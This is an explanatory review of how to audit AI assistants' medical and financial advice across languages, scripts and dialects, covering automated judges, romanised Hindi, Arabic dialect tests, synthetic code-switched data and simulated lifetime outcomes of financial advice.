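An AI judge's scores can change when its instructions are in the language of the answer, such as Hindi for a Hindi answer, instead of English. Mehrabi and colleagues tested this as one of nine ways of prompting four judges, across 27 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, switching from English raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points.

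The answers were identical, so an auditor could create or hide a gap in scores by translating the instructions, even if the assistant stayed the same. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, which may account for part of the effect. The choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of prompt, and a prompt that helped one judge often had no effect on another.

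Taking the majority verdict of three AI judges protects an auditor against having picked the worst one. In Fu and Liu's pass-or-fail tests, the majority verdict was more consistent across languages than the worst judge on four of five tasks, but more consistent than the best judge on only two.

A majority vote is less accurate than a single judge if each judge is usually wrong. If three judges each pass 60 percent of bad Swahili answers and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority passes 65 percent. Requiring all three to approve an answer would cut this to 22 percent, while passing 86 percent of the good ones. Real judges probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

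*When Languages Disagree* put each case to one judge in several languages. On a test of cause and effect, taking the majority verdict lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 59 to 49 percent, about the level of chance. Showing the judge its own conflicting verdicts and reasons, then asking again, raised its accuracy to 63 percent, and raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 85 to 89 percent. The gains were larger in low-resource languages, so this procedure could narrow the differences in a judge's accuracy between languages, but an auditor would still need to measure the remaining differences.

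Translating every answer into English before judging it might make the judge's English error rates apply to all languages. Mehrabi and colleagues found that this approach agreed least with human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.48 for the best method. This is weak evidence against using it for advice, because two of the three sets of human ratings covered text that was already in English. The third rated the quality of translations, and translating a clumsy Yoruba sentence into English removes much of what the raters were marking.

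Translating a Hindi answer before the judge scores it is more promising for checking whether the answer mentions the blood-pressure tablets. The translation cannot show whether the Hindi is clear, and the translator may correct a garbled dose or leave out a "not". Bilingual doctors should therefore compare some translations with the originals, and the auditor should still measure the judge's errors on translated answers separately.

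**Swapping the language of an answer.** The auditor can translate answers that doctors have already rated, have a native expert check the translations, and see whether the judge's marks change. In the invented example, translating the English answers into Swahili would raise their pass rate from 82 to 90 percent, although the advice is the same. Jain and Chopra used a similar swap to check that their judge was not simply marking Hindi down. The auditor should count good and bad answers separately, because a judge that is too harsh on good Swahili answers and too lenient on bad ones could still produce the right average.

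The judge should see one answer at a time. When Zhou and colleagues paired an English answer with one in another language, most judges tended to favour the English one if the question was in English. If the question was in the other language, some judges still favoured English and others favoured the other language. The researchers suspected that judges prefer text that resembles their training data, but the text's predictability to each judge explained only part of the preference.

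### Estimating errors when nobody knows the right marks

In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method for evaluating two imperfect medical tests without knowing which patients are ill. An auditor with no trusted ratings might hope to use it to evaluate automated judges.

Two judges mark the same answers in two groups. Each answer can pass with both judges, only the first, only the second, or neither. Within a group, the shares of answers in these four categories add up to 100 percent, so each group gives three independent figures, for a total of six. The six unknowns are the share of good answers in each group and the shares of good and bad answers that each judge passes. The six figures are enough to find them if the groups contain different shares of good answers, the judges' mistakes are unrelated, and each judge is equally accurate in both groups.

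If the groups are English and Swahili answers, the method assumes that each judge is equally accurate in both languages, which is what the auditor needs to test. Letting accuracy differ by language would add four unknowns but no new equations.

Suppose both judges have the error rates from the invented example and make unrelated mistakes. The equations then have no solution, because the shares of good and bad answers passed would have to add up to −128 percent, and the auditor would notice the problem. A smaller difference in error rates between languages is harder to notice. If the true pass rates are 85 percent in English and 50 percent in Swahili, and both judges pass 10 percent of bad English answers and 20 percent of bad Swahili ones, the method gives pass rates of 80 and 47 percent, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

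It makes more sense to use two groups within one language, such as Swahili answers from a strong assistant and a weak one. Even then, a judge may not be equally accurate on both groups. On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge Mistral Large passed good answers 38 percentage points more often than bad ones when marking Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 9 points more often when marking Gemma 3 12B. Two judge models trained on much of the same text are also likely to miss the same errors, which makes both look more accurate than they are.

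Pairing a judge with a doctor reduces that last problem. For the helpline, the method might be useful if the auditor can find only one Hindi-speaking doctor and doubts some of that doctor's ratings. The doctor and the judge could rate the same Hindi answers from two assistants, and the auditor could estimate the error rates of both without treating either one's ratings as the truth.

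## Dialects, scripts and code-switching

An auditor testing advice in Hindi has to decide what counts as Hindi. The helpline's callers may type the same question in Devanagari, in Latin letters, or in Latin letters with English words mixed in. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?", which means "What do I have to do to get this loan?" Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, so another caller might type *krna* for *karna*.

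Arabic speakers face a similar choice between Modern Standard Arabic, which is used in formal writing, and the regional dialects they speak and often type. These dialects have their own words and grammar and no standard spelling. Most Arabic tests use the standard language and most Hindi tests use Devanagari, so a good score may not apply to people who write the way they talk. English has dialects too, and in 2023 researchers asked chatbots banking questions in African American English as well as Telugu.

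### How an average hides a failing group

In a hypothetical test, the helpline's operator gives the assistant 1,000 messages in "Hindi", most of them in Devanagari because those were easiest to find.

| How the message is written | Messages in the test | Acceptable answers | Acceptable (%) | Share of real callers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 800 | 752 | 94 | 20 |
| Romanised Hindi | 150 | 123 | 82 | 50 |
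| Romanised Hindi mixed with English | 50 | 35 | 70 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 910 | 91 | 100 |

The assistant passes a floor of 90 percent, although four in five callers write in a form where it fails. A fairer average weights each form by its share of callers, which gives 0.2 × 94 + 0.5 × 82 + 0.3 × 70 = 80.8 percent. But even this average can hide failures in a small group. If speakers of one dialect make up 2 percent of callers, failing all of them would lower the average by at most 2 points. The auditor should therefore apply the floor to each form separately.

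### Real messages in two scripts

The best evidence on romanised text comes from an Indian charity for mothers and newborns, whose users send questions over WhatsApp. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) drew 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Annotators followed guidelines written with medical experts to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. The researchers then tested whether eight models chose the same labels as the annotators.

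The researchers scored the models by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is. Every model did worst on romanised messages. For the five strongest, scores were on average 1 to 8 points lower than in the usual script, but the drop reached 24 points for some combinations of model and language. These are the scores of two of the five.

| Language | Romanised messages in the sample | GPT-4o, usual script | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, usual script | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
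|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 702 of 860 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 210 of 463 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 165 of 418 | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 87 of 212 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 227 of 356 | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 383 of 523 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| All six together | 1,774 of 2,832 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

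The bottom row is a real example of a misleading average. GPT-4o's gap across all six languages combined is 2.6 points, which is smaller than its gap in any single language. This is because Hindi, where GPT-4o does well, makes up 40 percent of the romanised messages but only 15 percent of the others, which raises the romanised average. The plain average of the six gaps is 5.8 points.

The script itself causes at least part of the gap, though people who type in Latin letters may also ask harder questions. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o write each of 453 health messages from HealthBench in all six languages and both scripts, so the questions were the same in both. The romanised versions scored 5.4 points lower on average. Romanised messages don't seem to be harder for people. Annotators who independently labelled 200 of the real messages agreed on 87 percent of the romanised ones and 88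 percent of the rest.

### Where the estimate of two million errors comes from

Khullar and colleagues warn that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one charity. They multiply the number of people it has reached since 2014 by the romanised share of messages and the average loss in performance:

41 million × 0.56 × 0.086 ≈ 1.97 million

This is an illustration of scale more than a forecast. The charity has not used such a system with patients, and the calculation assumes that each of the 41 million people sends one message for a model to sort. The 56 percent is the romanised share of the study's sample, which was drawn to cover every language, and the share among all users could be higher or lower. An 8.6 percent drop in a performance score also does not mean that 8.6 percent more messages are mislabelled.

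Most of the gap between the scripts comes from non-emergencies. Averaged over four of the strongest models, the models recognised 83.4 percent of non-emergencies in the usual script and 67.4 percent in romanised text. They recognised nearly the same share of emergencies in both, 66.8 percent in the usual script and 65.4 percent in romanised text. They dismissed fewer of the romanised emergencies as non-urgent (15.3 against 21.2 percent) and more often said that they needed more information. Many of the extra errors would therefore lead to needless questions or referrals for worried mothers. That is a real burden, especially for an overstretched service, but missed emergencies are more dangerous, and the models missed about a third of them in every script, English included.

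### Understanding a message and still misjudging it

Some of these errors happen because the model misreads the message. Khullar and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to examine the reasoning that another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote while labelling romanised messages. In Kannada, 81 percent of its errors on the real messages followed a misreading. In Hindi the figure was 27 percent, so in most cases the model interpreted the message correctly but still chose the wrong label.

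On the HealthBench messages that the model had understood in both scripts, it scored 74.8 in the usual script, about the same as in English, and 70.9 in romanised text. The romanised score was 11.2 points lower in Kannada and 8.9 points lower in Marathi, but slightly higher in Punjabi.

In one real message, a user typed "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what to do and avoid in the eighth month. GPT-4o described this as a general inquiry with no symptoms, which should make it a non-emergency, but labelled it too vague to judge. It correctly labelled similar questions in English and in Marathi script. When models got romanised messages wrong, their explanations tended to include phrases such as "message vague" and "lacks details", whereas when they got messages in the usual script wrong, they more often discussed actual symptoms.

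The models seem to treat informal spelling as a sign that information is missing. But they wrote their explanations after choosing the label, so the explanations may not reveal what caused the choice. Partial misreading could also explain some of the penalty. GPT-5.1 counted a message as understood even if the model had lost minor details, and a minor detail can change how urgent a case is.

When GPT-4o converted the romanised messages to their usual script before they were answered, its own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. This is consistent with spelling being the obstacle.

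Khullar and colleagues based their remedy, *uncertainty-based selective routing*, on this result. The model first labels every message directly. A label of "emergency" or "non-emergency" stands. If the model responds that it lacks information, it makes a second pass, in which it rewrites the message cleanly in the language's usual script, reasons step by step and chooses again. Only 24 percent of messages needed the second pass with GPT-4o, and 16 percent with Qwen3-80B.

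On romanised messages, routing raised GPT-4o's score to 82.5 and the share of emergencies it caught from 64 to 69 percent. When every message went through the second pass, GPT-4o caught only 52 percent of emergencies. Routing can't catch an emergency that the model confidently labels a non-emergency, because that message never gets a second pass. A helpline could also ask the caller for the missing detail, but the researchers did not test this.

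### Arabic and its dialects

For Arabic, the most careful comparison is *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025). It uses 3,135 multiple-choice exam questions in 32 subjects, including clinical knowledge and nutrition, translated by hand into five dialects. For each dialect, one person translated the questions, a native speaker reviewed the translations and a third person settled disagreements. Other native speakers then scored a sample of the translations and found inaccuracies in about 5 percent of them. Scores can be compared across dialects because the questions are the same.

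Nineteen small and medium-sized open models averaged 62.8 percent accuracy in English, 51.9 percent in standard Arabic and 47.7 percent across the Arabic dialects. The dialect scores ranged from 45.0 percent for Moroccan to 49.8 percent for Emirati, and random guessing would have scored 25 percent. An auditor who compared English only with standard Arabic would have found a gap of 11 points and missed the 18-point gap between English and Moroccan Arabic.

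Larger models do better but don't close the gap. Jais-2-70B, an Arabic-focused model that the researchers added later, scored 76.2 percent in English, 70.7 in standard Arabic and 65.0 in Moroccan. Of the dialects, Moroccan also shared the fewest words with standard Arabic. The two versions shared 41 percent of their combined vocabulary, compared with 70 percent for the Saudi and standard Arabic versions.

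Naming the dialect in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average, but most of that gain came from two models that were weak in Arabic. Before translating callers' messages, an operator should therefore test whether doing so improves its own model's accuracy.

*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) is closer to patients' worries than exam questions about law and astronomy are. It uses 100 conversations between a patient and an assistant, based on cases that three Arabic-speaking physicians wrote. GPT-5.2 translated the conversations from standard Arabic into four dialects, with instructions to make them sound like real patients, and two native speakers per dialect corrected the result. Moroccan needed the most correction by far, because the model had often produced standard Arabic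 with a few Moroccan words added.

Each model then wrote the assistant's last reply, and an automated judge decided whether it reached the right clinical conclusion. The 18 models tested without extra training averaged 44 percent correct in standard Arabic, 38 to 40 percent in Emirati, Jordanian and Egyptian, and 34.5 percent in Moroccan. GPT-5.2 fell from 85 percent in standard Arabic to 76 percent in Moroccan, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 74 to 70. With 100 conversations, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

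If nobody had corrected the Moroccan Arabic conversations, the test would have measured performance in something closer to standard Arabic, and the gap would probably have looked smaller. This risk is greatest in the dialects that models handle worst, because a model that writes Moroccan Arabic poorly is also likely to read it poorly.

### Why artificial messages mislead

Real code-switched messages are hard to match across languages, so it is tempting to generate them by machine. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called CodeMixQA, made by having GPT-5.2 mix each of 1,000 hard factual English questions with another language. The test covers 12 languages in 16 variants, because Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear both in their usual script and in Latin letters.

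Winata and colleagues found that eleven models scored about 11 percent lower on average, in relative terms, on questions that mixed languages than on questions in English. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8 out of 100. The researchers compared the mixtures only with English, so the result does not show whether a Hindi-English mixture is harder for a model than plain Hindi.

GPT-5.2 mixed the languages in four ways, and native speakers rated a sample of 100 questions from 1 to 5 for how natural they sounded.

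| How GPT-5.2 mixed the languages | Average score of the models | Average naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing (English) | 16.9 | – |
| Swapping words at random | 14.5 | 3.53 |
| Mixing in whatever way seemed natural | 14.6 | 3.68 |
| Keeping English grammar | 14.9 | 2.99 |
| Keeping the other language's grammar | 14.4 | 3.88 |

The models did best on the mixtures that people found least natural and worst on the ones they found most natural. An auditor who generates Hinglish by dropping Hindi words into English sentences could therefore overestimate how well a model handles the Hinglish that users write. However, the differences in score are small and vary by model; Llama 3.3 did better when the mixture kept the grammar of the non-English language. Only one person rated the mixtures in nine of the 12 languages.

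Winata and colleagues report that models did better on messages that mixed languages more densely, but Das and colleagues found the reverse. They tested 8,400 romanised prompts in four Indian languages, and Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 68.7 percent in English to 61.2 percent at the heaviest of three levels of mixing. The results probably differ because "more mixing" meant different things in the two studies. Das and colleagues increased mixing by replacing more of the English words, while the densest mixtures in CodeMixQA tended to keep English grammar. Both results fit the idea that models do better the more English a message retains.

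Machine-made messages also differ from real ones in script and spelling. The Hindi reviewer for CodeMixQA noted that GPT-5.2 often used Devanagari in its mixed text, whereas people chatting in Hinglish mostly use Latin letters. Many of the mixed questions were more polished than the English originals, and none had abbreviated spellings like "krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". This may be why Winata and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two scripts, while Khullar and colleagues, who used real messages, found one in every language. The two studies also used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

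### Where to get the test messages

An auditor can collect real messages, pay native speakers to rewrite a fixed set of questions, or have a model generate them.

| | Real messages | Native rewriting | Machine generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Highest, but only for people who kept using the service | High, if writers type as they would on their own phones | Uneven, and worst in the dialects that models know least |
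| Privacy | Needs permission and the removal of names and other identifying details | Little risk | Little risk, if the original questions are invented |
| Cost | Cheap to collect, expensive to label | Expensive for every question and form | Very cheap until native speakers correct it |
| Comparability | Poor, because each group asks different questions | Good, because every form has the same questions | Good in principle, but the forms may differ in quality |

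Real messages don't include the questions of people who stopped using a chatbot. The Indian cataract chatbot told people typing in Latin letters that they were using the wrong language, which may have driven some of them away, and their later questions would not appear in its records. Personal details are also harder to remove from romanised text, because software that looks for names may not recognise unusual spellings.

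For the helpline, combining the methods is probably best. The auditor starts with a simple random sample of real messages and has native speakers record each message's script, dialect and rough amount of English. This gives the true share of each form, which a sample designed to cover every language, like that of Khullar and colleagues, cannot give. The auditor then draws extra messages in the rarer forms, so that there are enough of each to judge, and weights each form by its true share when calculating the overall average.

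Software is a poor substitute for native speakers in this step. Altakrori and colleagues asked their 19 models to identify the dialect of each question, and the models recognised the five dialects only 18 percent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. A tool designed to identify dialects was right only 52 percent of the time, even after the researchers grouped neighbouring countries together.

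Real messages show how well the assistant serves each group, but not whether the form of writing causes a difference. To test that, the auditor takes a few hundred of the real questions, removes personal details, and asks native speakers to retype each one in every form. Spelling varies from person to person, so several writers should share the work in each form without seeing each other's versions. Machine-generated versions are a cheap first check. If the assistant fails on tidy, artificial Hinglish, the operator can fix that before paying people to write more realistic versions.

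### What form the reply should take

When someone writes in Moroccan Arabic or Hinglish, an assistant could answer in the standard language, the dialect or the same mix of languages. Researchers have studied this choice much less than whether models understand the question.

Replies in the standard language are the easiest to check. It has fixed spelling, more doctors can review it, and models write it better. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* told every model to reply in standard Arabic, whatever dialect the patient used. But a caller with little schooling may struggle with formal prose. A well-written reply in dialect would be easier to follow, though GPT-5.2's attempts at Moroccan Arabic suggest that the reply may not be well written.

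Replying in the caller's mix of Hindi and English seems the natural choice for Hinglish. Das and colleagues measured how well models do this by telling them to keep to the user's style and counting how often the replies went back to mainly English. This count is a useful warning sign for the helpline, because a caller who uses words like "loan" and "tablet" may not be able to read a paragraph of English. It does not show whether callers understood the replies that kept to the mix.

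A sensible default is to reply in the script and mix of languages that the caller used, keep drug names, doses and warnings in wording that a doctor has approved, and let the caller ask for another form. The script someone types in is weak evidence of what they can read, since many people type Hindi in Latin letters only because it is quicker. The operator could find out which form of reply works best with the same kind of randomised trial as for cultural adaptation.

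As with Hindi, doctors can check the advice, but people who write in that form every day should judge whether it is clear. Speakers of a neighbouring dialect may not be good enough judges. When Altakrori and colleagues checked their translations, they found that some of the Emirati ones used Saudi words instead of more common local terms, and sent them back for revision. The judges' education matters too. Nearly all the raters for CodeMixQA had university degrees and many worked in language research, so what sounded natural to them may not sound natural to the helpline's callers.

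An automated judge needs checking in each form of a language, as well as in each language. In the Arabic medical work, the researchers instructed the judge not to mark replies down for switching languages or using English medical terms. That is reasonable for scoring the diagnosis, but a reply the patient couldn't follow could still count as correct. The researchers noticed that replies from the models they had trained further were often short and code-switched, and probably communicated less well than their scores suggest.

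They validated the judge on short exam answers in standard Arabic, where it ranked the models almost exactly as medical students did but was far stricter. It passed 62 percent of GPT-5.2's answers and 26 percent of Mistral Small's, while the students passed 84 percent and 50 percent. They did not check whether it was equally strict on the dialect conversations.

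## Financial advice judged by its consequences

A doctor can usually tell the helpline's auditor whether a painkiller is safe with blood-pressure tablets. It is harder to judge whether the man with the fixed deposit should withdraw it to pay off his loan, and two competent advisers might disagree even in the same language. Laws, taxes and financial products also differ between countries and change over time. In *Can LLMs be Good Financial Advisors?*, Lakkaraju, Vuruma and colleagues (2023) asked how to write reference answers when the right answers keep changing.

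### Facts, suitability and preferences

Part of the man's question has a definite answer. Suppose he has 100,000 rupees in a deposit that pays 7 percent and has a year left, and he owes 100,000 rupees at 14 percent. If he leaves both alone for the year, he earns 7,000 rupees and pays 14,000, so he loses 7,000. If he withdraws the deposit, pays the bank a penalty of 1,000 rupees and clears the loan, he loses 1,000. Paying off the loan therefore saves him 6,000 rupees, and a little more if he pays tax on the deposit's interest.

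That doesn't settle what he should do. If the deposit is his only reserve and his pay is irregular, using it to clear the loan may soon force him to borrow again at a higher rate. Advisers use the term *suitability* for whether advice fits the client's income, debts, knowledge and ability to bear a loss. A man who could safely clear the loan may still prefer to have cash in the bank, so each part of the advice needs its own test.

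| Part of the advice | What the auditor checks | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Interest, penalties, tax rules and product details | Reference answers for each country, used in every language |
| Suitability | Whether the advice fits this client's circumstances | Local financial professionals judge replies against a full client file |
| Preferences | Whether the advice follows what the client wants | Change a stated preference and compare the effect in each language |

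To test suitability, the auditor can also change one fact at a time. Adding "my pay is irregular" to the English and Hindi messages should make both replies more cautious about emptying the deposit. To test whether advice reflects preferences, the auditor can change only the caller's stated risk tolerance, as *Same Person, Different Advice* did. If that change moved the recommended share of savings in stocks by 14 percentage points in English and 4 in Hindi, the assistant would be largely ignoring what Hindi-speaking callers want, even if the average recommendation were the same in both languages.

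These tests can show that advice differs between languages, but not how much the difference would cost. An assistant might tell English-speaking callers to save 18 percent of their income and Hindi-speaking callers to save 15 percent, and a professional might consider both acceptable. To compare them, the auditor needs to know what happens to someone who follows each recommendation for years.

### A simulated lifetime of following the advice

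Taha Choukhmane and three other economists at MIT and Stanford developed a way to estimate this in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked about 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept messages from 952 people after removing responses that looked AI-written or missed the point. The descriptions of people's finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

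The economists then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, one year at a time. The software sorted the real messages into 12 groups by the writer's employment, age and income, and drew one at random from the group that matched the simulated person. One example in the paper starts with a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings. The software drew a message from a 23-year-old who earned about $30,000 and wanted a "slow gain". It replaced the writer's age and income with the simulated person's and kept the rest of the wording.

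OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words. It suggested building an emergency fund, saving 15 to 30 percent of income and buying a broad stock fund. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, used fixed rules to convert this advice into dollar amounts. It took the midpoint of the savings range, 22.5 percent of income, or $6,633, and put $1,000 into safe assets and $5,633 into diversified stocks.

The simulation then drew that year's events at random. The young worker kept the job, income rose to $36,528 and the stocks grew to $6,247. The next year began from those figures, with a new message from another real person. A full run takes 68,000 rounds of advice, each needing one reply from the adviser and one conversion of that reply into figures.

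The simulation is based on American data on pay, unemployment, taxes and Social Security. Safe savings earn 2 percent a year after inflation, and stocks earn 6.4 percentage points more on average, with large swings. The economists compared the results with *life-cycle theory*, the standard economic account of how people should manage money over a lifetime. Under this theory, people should save while they earn, draw on their savings when they lose a job or retire, and usually hold fewer stocks as they get older.

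By that standard, the advice was better than what most of the respondents were doing. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, while more than 99 percent of the simulated people owned some at some point. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone who followed the advice had a substantial reserve by age 30. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

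The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. People who followed it after losing their jobs cut their spending by about half, although many had savings they could have lived on. After stocks rose or fell, GPT-5.2 rarely told people to move existing money to restore the balance between stocks and safer assets. It also told people to save so much that the economists could explain the advice only by assuming that people valued next year's spending more than this year's. The economists' detailed prompt improved the advice on spending and saving, but not on rebalancing.

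### How the advice varied with the person asking

The economists next ran the simulation with messages from one group of people at a time. Each group had the same pay, job losses and market returns, so differences in wealth between the groups came from the messages and the replies.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Wealth at 60 | Total saved by 60, ignoring investment gains above the safe rate | Share in risky assets (points) |
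|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −4.1% | −0.5% | −3.5 |
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | −4.1% | +1.4% | −2.4 |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | −5.7% | −4.3% | −0.2 |

Women ended up with about $60,000 less, and people with low financial literacy with about $46,000 less, because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks to them. People new to AI advice ended up with about $100,000 less because it recommended that they save less.

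The economists tested whether GPT-5.2 was reacting to the writer's sex or to the message by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83 percent of messages that did not mention gender. Messages written by women led to a share of risky assets 0.92 points lower than messages written by men with the same label. The label "woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. Nearly two-thirds of this gap therefore came from how people asked, and the rest from how the model treated the label. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men words such as "strategy" and "crypto".

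Advice to hold fewer stocks is not necessarily worse, because a cautious person may accept less expected wealth for a smaller chance of a large loss. The economists say the model's advice may reflect a reasonable guess about that preference. The wealth gap also depends on the returns they assumed. If stocks earn an extra 6.4 percent a year, a stock share 3.5 percentage points lower reduces wealth by about 0.22 percent a year, or roughly 4 percent over 20 years. If the extra return were half as large, the gap would be about half as large.

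### How the simulation could compare languages

The study used messages from American adults and did not compare languages, so what follows is a proposal for extending it.

The helpline's auditor would recruit Indian adults who normally write in English, Hindi or Hinglish and ask each to write to the assistant as they would on their own phones. Every run would use the same simulated people, with the same pay, job losses and market returns. Only the messages and the language of the replies would change. The auditor would need many writers, because simulating more lifetimes doesn't make up for having few real messages. Even the smallest of the 12 American groups had 43 people.

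Indian economists would have to replace the simulation's American taxes, pensions, job risks and returns with Indian ones, and change its investment categories. The American version groups gold with cryptocurrency and makes that category about as volatile as a single company's shares. Many Indian families save in gold, so if Hindi replies recommended it more often, an uncorrected simulation would make those replies look reckless. For callers in different countries, the auditor would vary language and country separately.

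Translation could serve the same purpose as the gender labels. Native speakers would translate each English message into Hindi and each Hindi message into English, keeping the vagueness and mistakes. Suppose the simulated people have these average amounts at age 60, in millions of rupees.

| Who wrote the messages | Assistant reads and replies in English | Assistant reads and replies in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
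| English writers | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Hindi writers | 9.5 | 9.1 |

The gap between English writers using English and Hindi writers using Hindi is 0.9 million rupees. Switching the language accounts for 0.4 million, and differences in what people wrote account for 0.5 million. The operator should try to fix the language part by improving the assistant's answers in Hindi. It could reduce the part due to what people wrote by having the assistant ask for missing details before giving advice. Some of that part may be legitimate, though, if Hindi writers asked for safer investments.

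For that reason, the auditor shouldn't rank languages by average wealth alone. Suppose the English advice gives a retired person an even chance of 400,000 or 200,000 rupees a year to spend, and the Hindi advice gives a steady 250,000. The English average is higher, at 300,000. Economists compare such outcomes by calculating the *certainty equivalent*, the steady amount that a person would find just as good as the gamble:

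certainty equivalent = (average of c^(1 − γ))^(1 ÷ (1 − γ))

Here c is yearly spending and γ (gamma) measures how much the person dislikes risk. For someone with a γ of 2, the English gamble is worth about 267,000 rupees, so the English advice is better. For someone with a γ of 5, it is worth about 234,000, so the Hindi advice is better. The economists estimated that GPT-5.2's advice suited someone with a γ of about 5.2. An auditor could estimate the γ that an assistant's advice suits in each language, to see whether it treats Hindi-speaking callers as more cautious than they say they are.

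The auditor can judge some outcomes without knowing a person's preferences. Few people would choose to halve their spending after losing a job while they still had ample savings, or to keep all their money in one company's shares. They could count how often the advice leads to such outcomes in each language.

### What the simulation could hide

The helpline's example would not fit the model, because the simulated people cannot borrow. The economists left descriptions of debt in the messages, so GPT-5.2 could recommend paying off a credit card, but the simulation did not track the balance or the interest. To simulate the man with the fixed deposit, the auditor would need to add loans, their interest rates and the penalty for early withdrawal.

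Converting the replies into figures can also hide the mistakes an auditor is looking for. The reply to the 22-year-old recommended a 401(k) and a Roth IRA, two American retirement accounts. If the assistant gave that answer in Hindi to someone in India, the software would still record a purchase of diversified stocks, although that person could not open either account. The conversion would also hide vagueness, because the simulation would treat advice to save "5 to 40 percent" the same as advice to save "15 to 30 percent", which has the same midpoint. Local professionals should therefore read a sample of the replies alongside the converted figures.

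Converting Hindi replies may be less accurate than converting English ones, which could create a gap by itself. The 200-word limit could also create one, because 200 words of Hindi and 200 words of English may not hold the same amount of advice. To check for these effects, the auditor could have bilingual people convert some of the replies by hand and repeat the comparison without the limit.

A larger assumption is that everyone understands the advice and follows it exactly. If the Hindi replies are stiff and confusing, real callers may ignore them, but simulated callers will still follow them. The simulation also allows only one message and one reply, so it cannot show whether the assistant asks useful follow-up questions in one language but not in another.

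The simulation is also a poor test of suitability. Each simulated person gets a message from a different real person every year, so someone may write like a nervous saver at 40 and an eager investor at 41. This is reasonable for estimating a group's average, but it cannot show whether the assistant serves a particular nervous saver well. Averages can also hide a few very bad outcomes, so the auditor should report how many simulated people run out of money in each language, as well as how much the typical person has.

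### The evidence across languages

There is much less evidence on financial advice in different languages than on medical advice. Medical researchers have put the same questions to dozens of models in a dozen languages, had doctors rate replies in two languages, and tested models on thousands of real patients' messages. Most multilingual financial studies use exam questions, company documents or true-or-false claims. Meng's trilingual receptionist at a financial institution mostly got questions about politics. None of these financial studies shows whether a client who followed the advice would be worse off in one language than in another.

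The oldest study is now only of historical interest. In 2023, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard 13 personal-finance questions, ten in standard English, one in African American English and two in Telugu. In one question, a customer who owed $2,000 on a credit card with a $2,800 limit asked whether to spend another $1,000 now or later. Bard gave a reasonable answer to the African American English version, while ChatGPT understood it only on the second attempt. Bard did not support Telugu, and ChatGPT's Telugu answers were incomplete and hard to follow. The dialect question used spellings such as "lateh" for "later", which may not be how speakers of the dialect type.

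Models have improved a lot since then, at least on exams. *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (Ayela and Sahni, 2026) reports the results of a competition with 200 financial exam questions in each language. The best team scored 97.5 percent in English and Arabic, 96.5 percent in Chinese and 92.0 percent in Hindi. Ayela and Sahni's system, which used smaller open models, scored 73.5 percent in Hindi and 69.5 percent in English. The questions came mostly from different exams in each language, so neither set of scores measures a language gap.

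*Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (Choi, George and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, used the same questions in every language. GPT-4.1 translated 50 questions about US companies' annual reports, along with the relevant passages and reference answers, into Hindi, Spanish and German. Three other models, each run at three settings, averaged 82.9 percent in Hindi, 78.9 percent in English and 77.1 percent in German. On 400 general-knowledge questions, however, English scored highest at every setting, and Hindi tended to be the weakest of these four languages.

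Hindi's lead over English on the financial questions, which Choi and colleagues call a reversal, amounts to two questions in 50. Running nine versions of the models on the same 50 questions does little to show how they would do on others. The researchers describe the test as a pilot and want a larger one. The test also measured whether models could find and use figures in a document, which is very different from telling a saver what to do. The models' stated confidence in their wrong answers averaged 0.90 out of 1, so confidence is a poor way for any operator to decide which answers a person should check.

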